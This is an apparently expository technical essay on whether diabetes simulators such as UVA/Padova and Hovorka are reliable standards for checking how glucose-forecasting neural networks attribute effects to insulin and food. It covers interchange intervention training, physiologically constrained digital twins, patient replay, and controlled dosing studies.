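A nonzero insulin attribution under marginal removal proves that the network uses insulin, since a forecaster that ignores insulin, like DLinear, always gets exactly zero. A nonzero gap in a like-for-like check, beyond sampling error, proves that the network differs from the simulator somewhere among the inputs that SHAP evaluated. But a network that uses insulin can also get an attribution of zero, and a network that shows no gap can still be wrong at another dose.

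Showing that more insulin lowers the forecast requires a response test at the dose in question, even when the attributions match the simulator's. If the network will recommend correction doses between meals, some of the tests must leave out food, because the match may come from errors in the food and insulin effects that cancel each other. Showing when insulin acts requires the whole predicted curve after a dose, because the attributions of older doses leave out any effect the glucose readings already reflect.

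The same applies to advice drawn from an explanation. A large negative attribution for the latest bolus can explain an alarm, but the forecast must be rerun with a smaller bolus to find out whether that would have prevented the alarm. Whether the smaller bolus would have prevented the low glucose itself depends on the patient's body, and the simulator can predict that only if its equations fit that patient.

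## Whether the simulator is accurate enough to be the standard

A like-for-like check compares a network with a simulator, but a patient's safety depends on how the network compares with the patient. Write f for the network, g for the simulator and h for the patient's true response to the same inputs. If the background data and removal rule are the same for all three, the linearity of Shapley values gives

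φ(f) − φ(h) = φ(f − g) + φ(g − h)

The check measures only the first term on the right. The second term is the simulator's error, which can hide a fault in the network or create the appearance of one. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers someone's glucose by 25 mg/dL, but the simulator uses 40. For a dose 2 units above the background average, insulin's attribution is −50 mg/dL in a correct network and −80 mg/dL in the simulator, so the check reports a gap of 30 mg/dL even though the network is correct. A network that copied the simulator would show no gap but would overstate insulin's effect by 30 mg/dL.

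### The evidence behind the equations

A glucose reading shows only the net result of several flows. Apart from losses in the urine,

change in blood glucose = inflow from food + release by the liver − uptake by the body

If glucose rises by 2 mg/dL a minute, the meal could be adding 5, the liver adding 1 and the body removing 4, or the flows could be 3, 2 and 3. Home records cannot distinguish these cases, but tracer studies can. Researchers add glucose labelled with a rare isotope to a meal and measure how much of it appears in the blood. They also infuse labelled glucose into a vein to estimate the liver's release and the body's uptake. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version of UVA/Padova was calibrated on a meal test with three tracers.

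Glucose traces also provide evidence that the simulator is accurate. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports agreement between the simulator and measurements in people, and *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that daily traces from the 2017 version closely match real CGM data. For checking attributions, this evidence is weaker than the tracer studies because a simulator, like a network, could reproduce total glucose while getting the separate effects of food and insulin wrong.

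### What the FDA accepted

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted UVA/Padova in place of animal trials of algorithms that control insulin pumps, so a developer can go straight from simulation to a trial in people. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes the acceptance as covering pumps driven by such algorithms. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes it more broadly, as covering preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, and gives new forms of insulin and glucose sensors as further examples.

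Acceptance of a simulator does not replace human trials. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that a controller that does well in simulation may not do well in people. Simulation helps test extreme situations and the controller's stability, and rule out designs that work badly.

A simulator can be accurate enough for testing insulin controllers and still be a poor standard for attributions. A controller gets a new glucose reading every five minutes, so if insulin works less well than expected, the controller can give more. Its results may therefore be similar across simulators that assume somewhat different insulin effects. An attribution check has no such feedback, so the simulator's error directly affects the comparison.

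Some studies also cite the FDA's acceptance of the simulator to justify using a copy of it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* uses one such copy, Simglucose, and describes the FDA-approved simulator as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". But the FDA accepted the original software for a particular use, and Simglucose implements only the oldest version of that software.

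### Three versions of UVA/Padova

Each new version corrected a fault that could have misled an attribution check.

| Version | Main change | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First version accepted by the FDA | The frequency of low glucose did not fully match clinical trials, and insulin worked equally well all day |
| 2013 | Better equations for low glucose | Insulin still worked equally well all day |
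| 2017 | Insulin sensitivity varies during the day, and glucose rises in the early morning | Long-acting insulins had to be added later |

Esponera and Cinà credit Roberto Visentin and colleagues, who compared the simulator with clinical trials in 2014, with finding the first fault. Because of the second fault, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A network that had correctly learned from a patient's records that insulin works less well at breakfast than at dinner would therefore appear wrong at one meal or both when checked against the 2008 or 2013 version.

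Open-source studies generally use the 2008 version. Esponera and Cinà chose it because the official software for the later versions had no academic licence. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* also used an open-source copy, because the proprietary software only accepts algorithms built in Matlab's Simulink. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version, 3.2, but that version also assumes constant insulin sensitivity, which the paper acknowledges can limit simulations with several meals.

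The weakness at low glucose is more serious for a safety check. Kushner and colleagues found their networks' largest violations at normal and low glucose, and the 2008 version is least reliable at low glucose.

### Missing causes and wrong constants

A simulator can be wrong in its structure or in its parameters. A structural error is a missing or incorrect equation, such as one that leaves out exercise. A parameter error is a wrong constant in an otherwise correct equation, such as an absorption time that is too short for a particular person. Fitting the constants to that person's records can correct a parameter error but not a structural one, though it may hide a structural error by distorting the constants.

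The Hovorka model that Emerson and colleagues used has no terms for exercise or stress, and it represents a meal only as a quantity of carbohydrate, although fat delays absorption. Its constants were defaults or came from body weight, which each person had reported only once, even though some records ran for more than three years. The model had the largest median error in every scenario tested, including meals, nights, exercise and low glucose, and the network it was used to judge had the smallest.

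The network did not model exercise well either. Emerson and colleagues retrained it on one person's records with about 2,500 labels for exercise and high-fat meals. Its median error rose from 1.9 to 2.4 mg/dL, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that the labels contained too little detail.

Defenders of the simulator can reply that this comparison hardly tested insulin's effect, because the forecasts were for five minutes ahead, when almost none of a new dose has reached the blood. A model can do well at that horizon by following the recent trend and adapting to unlogged food. The Hovorka model had a larger forecasting error, but it could still be right about the direction of insulin's effect.

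Poor default parameters also leave the direction unchanged. In the simplified model from the previous section, a dose of U units lowers glucose after t minutes by

s · U · F(t), where F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/tmax) · exp(−t/tmax)

Here s is the total fall in glucose per unit of insulin, and F(t) is the share of the dose absorbed so far. For any positive s and tmax, insulin lowers glucose, and a larger dose lowers it more, but the timing and size of the fall depend on their values. The table uses a total fall of 40 mg/dL per unit and the average and typical range of absorption times from Boiroux's virtual patients.

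| Time since a 1-unit dose | Fall if tmax = 44 min | Fall if tmax = 55 min | Fall if tmax = 74 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 16 mg/dL | 12 mg/dL | 8 mg/dL |
| 120 minutes | 30 mg/dL | 26 mg/dL | 19 mg/dL |
| 240 minutes | 39 mg/dL | 37 mg/dL | 33 mg/dL |

After an hour, the largest fall is twice the smallest, even though all three people are equally sensitive to insulin.

### Which claims a simulator can support

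| Claim | What it depends on | Support from a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: insulin lowers glucose and food raises it | The direction of each flow | Strong |
| Dose order: a larger dose lowers glucose more | The direction of each flow | Strong |
| Delay: when the effect starts and peaks | Absorption and action times | A range of times |
| Magnitude: the fall in mg/dL per unit | Insulin sensitivity, which varies with the person, the hour and activity | A wide range |
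| Individual response: what a dose will do to this person today | All of the above, for one person on one day | Weak, unless researchers fit the simulator to the person and test it on other doses |

The sign and dose order are least certain when glucose is already low, because the body may release glucagon or other hormones that raise glucose.

This ordering helps separate Emerson and colleagues' stronger findings from their weaker ones. The simulator cannot produce their network's rise in glucose five minutes after insulin with any plausible constants. The network's early carbohydrate peak is less conclusive because, although it falls outside Boiroux's typical range for carbohydrate absorption, so do about a third of his virtual patients.

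Dosing software needs the less certain claims too, because the dose it recommends depends on the size of the fall.

### When agreement is circular

If researchers use a simulator to make or alter the training data, or build the network from the simulator's equations, the network should agree with the simulator whether or not the simulator is right. In the formula at the start of this section, both practices shrink φ(f − g) and leave φ(g − h) unchanged.

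Emerson and colleagues used the Hovorka model to decide where to add missing meals, so their relabelled data have this problem. Suppose the default constants overstate insulin's effect on someone. The model then predicts that glucose will fall too far, and the search adds a meal to account for the higher real reading. A network trained on these records learns a strong insulin effect partly from meals the person never ate, and its attributions move closer to the Hovorka curve.

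This kind of agreement can still show that a network has learned a set of equations, which is useful for replacing a slow simulator with a fast one. But evidence about patients has to come from data that the simulator did not influence.

### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training makes parts of a network behave like chosen parts of a causal model. Esponera and Cinà used it to train a network on Simglucose. Their network has 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's equations, connected in the same pattern. One training step works as follows:

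1. Take two virtual patients, called the base and the source.
2. In the simulator, run the base patient but replace one internal quantity, such as the insulin under the skin, with the source patient's value. Record the resulting glucose.
3. Make the same replacement in the network by swapping the output of the matching module.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two glucose values.

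This difference made up 75% of the training penalty, and ordinary prediction error made up the rest. The inputs were nine measures of the patient's initial state, nine glucose readings from before breakfast, the carbohydrate and the insulin dose. The network predicted glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after the meal.

Because the network predicts each time point in a single step, Esponera and Cinà removed the time dimension from the simulator's causal structure. This left two loops, one between blood and tissue glucose and one between blood and liver insulin. They deleted terms from the equations to break the loops, then ran the experiment with both the altered and the original equations. They generated 200 virtual patients for training and validation and tested the network on the 30 that come with Simglucose. The study included no real patients, and they recommend using the OhioT1DM records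 as a next step.

The table gives the average absolute error in mg/dL over ten training runs. The unconnected network has the same 13 modules but no links between them.

| Minutes after the meal | Altered equations: interchange training | Altered equations: ordinary training | Original equations: interchange training | Original equations: ordinary training | Original equations: interchange training, unconnected network |
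|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 9.8 |
| 45 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 27.4 |
| 120 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 31.5 |

Interchange training reduced the error at every horizon, but by less than 3 mg/dL, and the researchers had too little data for a significance test. With the altered equations, it reduced the root-mean-square error by about 1.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 0.5 mg/dL at 45 minutes. The paper gives these reductions as about 16 and 23 mg/dL, but those are the errors that remained after interchange training.

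Copying the simulator's structure did not improve accuracy in this experiment. Esponera and Cinà suggest that the connections between modules helped the network predict more accurately, but the unconnected network had a smaller error at all four horizons. However, the unconnected network's two-hour forecasts were nearly the same for every patient.

The errors after a swap are also hard to interpret. With the altered equations and a 30-minute forecast, the error was 1.21 mg/dL for nine of the 12 modules listed, including those for food in the stomach and insulin in the liver. Perhaps most swaps barely changed glucose, in which case a small error would be weak evidence that the network had learned insulin's role.

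The altered equations provide an unplanned example of circularity, because the network agreed well with equations that the researchers knew to be less realistic. Esponera and Cinà acknowledge that deleting the loops significantly changed the simulated glucose, which no longer fully reflected how patients respond. Yet the network's error at two hours was 19.0 mg/dL against the altered equations, compared with 32.7 mg/dL against the original ones.

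They also propose deliberately training the network with incorrect knowledge. For example, one could double the insulin absorption time in the equations and repeat the experiment. If the network matched the false equations just as well, its agreement with the original equations would not be evidence that those are correct.

### Physiologically constrained digital twins

A digital twin is a model fitted to one person so that researchers can test treatments on it. Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) built 394 of them in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*. Each twin combines a population network, which follows a simulator's structure and is shared by all the twins, with an individual network, which corrects the population network's predictions for one person.

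The population network has ten small sub-networks. Each one calculates how fast one quantity, such as insulin in the blood, changes, using only the quantities that affect it in the equations. The researchers trained the network on data from 323,400 simulated days, which included late boluses and doses that were too large or too small. They then checked the direction of each effect with the paired-network method that Kushner and colleagues developed for whole forecasters. For example, more insulin in the first store under the skin should make that store drain faster. Two sub-networks had no violations, and the others had only tiny ones, at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose.

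The individual network receives some of the same internal quantities, along with heart rate, sleep, the hour of the day and whether it is a weekend. It adds a correction to the rate at which glucose changes. The researchers trained it on two weeks of a person's records from a large exercise study, then simulated five-hour periods from the remaining days.

The table compares average outcomes in the real records with those from the twins and other models. The equations in the second to fourth rows come from the simulator that generated the training data.

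| Source of the glucose values | Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 74.4% | 3.0% | 147.2 |
| Equations with population constants | 66.4% | 5.9% | 153.2 |
| Closest of 99 existing virtual patients | 64.7% | 6.0% | 153.8 |
| Equations with fitted insulin sensitivity | 71.9% | 7.1% | 140.8 |
| Population network alone | 65.6% | 1.3% | 165.0 |
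| Complete digital twins | 75.1% | 2.5% | 149.2 |

The twins' averages were statistically equivalent to the real ones, within margins of 5 percentage points for time in range and 1 point for time below range. Fitting insulin sensitivity in the equations brought time in range closer to the real value but made time below range less accurate. This suggests that parameter error was only part of the problem.

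Matching averages do not show that a twin responds correctly to insulin, because errors in opposite directions can cancel across people and hours. The twins' root-mean-square error was 27 mg/dL at 30 minutes, 41 at one hour and 54 at two hours, so they could match time in range and still be far off on individual readings.

The match in time below range is also less impressive than it looks. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues chose the training penalty for missed lows so that the twins would approximate overall time below range in the training weeks. In the test weeks, the twins still underestimated it around exercise (2.7% against 3.8%) and meals (1.9% against 3.4%), failing the equivalence test both times. The paper reports that they passed during sleep, but the averages there, 3.7% and 2.6%, differ by more than the 1-point margin.

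The extra inputs did help with exercise. Without them, simulated time below range around physical activity was only 0.8%. Adding heart rate alone raised it to 1.6%, and adding all the inputs raised it to 2.7%. A simulator with no information about exercise would miss this risk however well its insulin constants were fitted.

The conformance check tested only the population network, not the complete twin. The individual network has no stated limit on the direction of its response to insulin. If extra insulin lowered the population network's rate of change by 1 mg/dL a minute and raised the individual network's by 1.5, it would raise the twin's glucose. The researchers tried three meal sizes and three insulin-to-carbohydrate ratios on every twin, but they reported only medians and the middle half of the responses, so a reversed response in a few twins would not be visible.

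The researchers also changed the meal records considerably before training. People had logged 44,133 meals. After the researchers applied a meal-detection algorithm and matched meals to boluses, there were 51,497, and only 11,205 of the logged meals kept their original size and time. This probably corrected many omissions, but any algorithm that infers meals from glucose has to assume something about how food affects glucose, so the twins' food responses may partly reflect that assumption.

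### Replaying one patient's record

ReplayBG, the tool used in the dosing test by Prendin and colleagues, uses Bergman's minimal model with added equations for insulin under the skin and food in the gut. It fits the model to a person's record with a Bayesian method, starting from plausible values for the constants and adjusting them using the recorded glucose, insulin and meals. It then keeps the fitted constants for the replay.

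The fit can't easily separate the effect of food from that of insulin, for the same reason that a network can't. In the earlier example, a 60-gram meal with 6 units of insulin raises glucose by 60 mg/dL. The constants could be 3 mg/dL per gram and 20 mg/dL per unit (180 − 120 = 60), or 4 and 30 (240 − 180 = 60). But the two pairs give different results when the simulator replays the period with a correction of 4 units. If glucose would otherwise have been 200 mg/dL, it falls to 120 with the first pair and to 80 with the second.

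The shape of the trace also gives some information, because food usually acts faster than insulin. When the record is not enough to settle the question, the answer depends on the starting assumptions. Prendin and colleagues selected periods with no later food or corrections. This kept other events out of the fit, but it also removed the separate insulin doses that would have helped most.

A replay is most reliable for small changes to the recorded treatment, within the period used to fit the simulator. It assumes that the person's insulin sensitivity and activity would have been the same. It also cannot test whether insulin lowers glucose, because the simulator's equations already assume that it does.

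Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues note that ReplayBG has yet to be evaluated more comprehensively on real-world data. In a similar approach, their equations with fitted insulin sensitivity produced more than twice as much time below range as the real data showed. This is only indirect evidence about ReplayBG, because they fitted three constants to two weeks of records and then simulated later days.

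### A band of curves from many virtual patients

Researchers can allow for parameter error by comparing a network with many virtual patients instead of one average curve. They would give each virtual patient the same extra dose and plot the range of responses. The table shows such a range for one unit of insulin in the simplified model, with absorption times from 44 to 74 minutes and, for illustration, a total fall of 30 to 50 mg/dL.

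| Time since the dose | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |
| 120 minutes | 14 mg/dL | 38 mg/dL |
| 240 minutes | 25 mg/dL | 49 mg/dL |

If a network predicts a fall of 10 mg/dL after an hour, its prediction is consistent with at least one patient in this band, even if the average curve shows a fall of 12 mg/dL, but a predicted fall of 30 mg/dL is inconsistent with all of them.

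The comparison should use whole curves as well as individual times. A network that predicts a fall of 19 mg/dL after one hour and 15 after two is inside the band both times, but its predicted glucose rises in the second hour, which happens in none of these virtual patients. To detect this, one can find the virtual patient whose whole curve is closest to the network's and report the remaining difference.

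Simglucose has only 30 virtual patients, so a wide band may require new ones. Esponera and Cinà generated new patients from distributions estimated from those 30, which may miss unusual people. A band also doesn't account for structural errors, since all its curves come from the same equations.

### A second simulator

A second simulator can reveal structural errors in the first if it uses different equations and supporting data. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* names two alternatives to UVA/Padova. One is a virtual population that includes the effects of exercise, and the other is Dosing-RL Gym, which extends Bergman's minimal model with meals.

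The first appears to be the simulator that Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues used to train their population network. The equations they give for it have the same two insulin stores and three insulin actions as the Hovorka model, so, as with UVA/Padova, its agreement with Hovorka on insulin absorption would not be independent confirmation. It could still add information about exercise.

Comparing simulators is more informative where they differ, such as in how they respond to low glucose or the time of day. If a network's curve lies between two simulators' curves, it is fair to conclude that the standard is uncertain there.

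### Controlled dosing in people

Measuring φ(g − h), the simulator's own error, requires data from people. Namazi and Shakeri list using simulated rather than real interventions as a limitation of their response tests. A clinic could measure insulin's action with a glucose clamp, in which staff give a dose of insulin and then infuse just enough glucose to keep the blood level constant. The infusion rate then shows the insulin's effect over time, with no meal affecting the measurement.

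A trial at home could make small, random changes to doses. Suppose a doctor approves a 10% increase in someone's usual 5-unit meal bolus, and a program adds it at a random half of the meals. The program's choice doesn't depend on the meal or on current glucose, so the average difference in later glucose between the two groups of meals is the effect of the extra half unit. If the true effect is 40 mg/dL per unit, that difference is 20 mg/dL.

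Glucose after meals varies widely, so the trial needs many meals. If the standard deviation is 50 mg/dL, the difference between the means of two groups of n meals has a standard error of 50 × √(2/n). Reducing it to 5 mg/dL takes 200 meals in each group, or 400 in all. Twenty people eating three meals a day would provide them in about a week, but the result would be an average over those people. One person would need about four and a half months, during which their insulin sensitivity could change.
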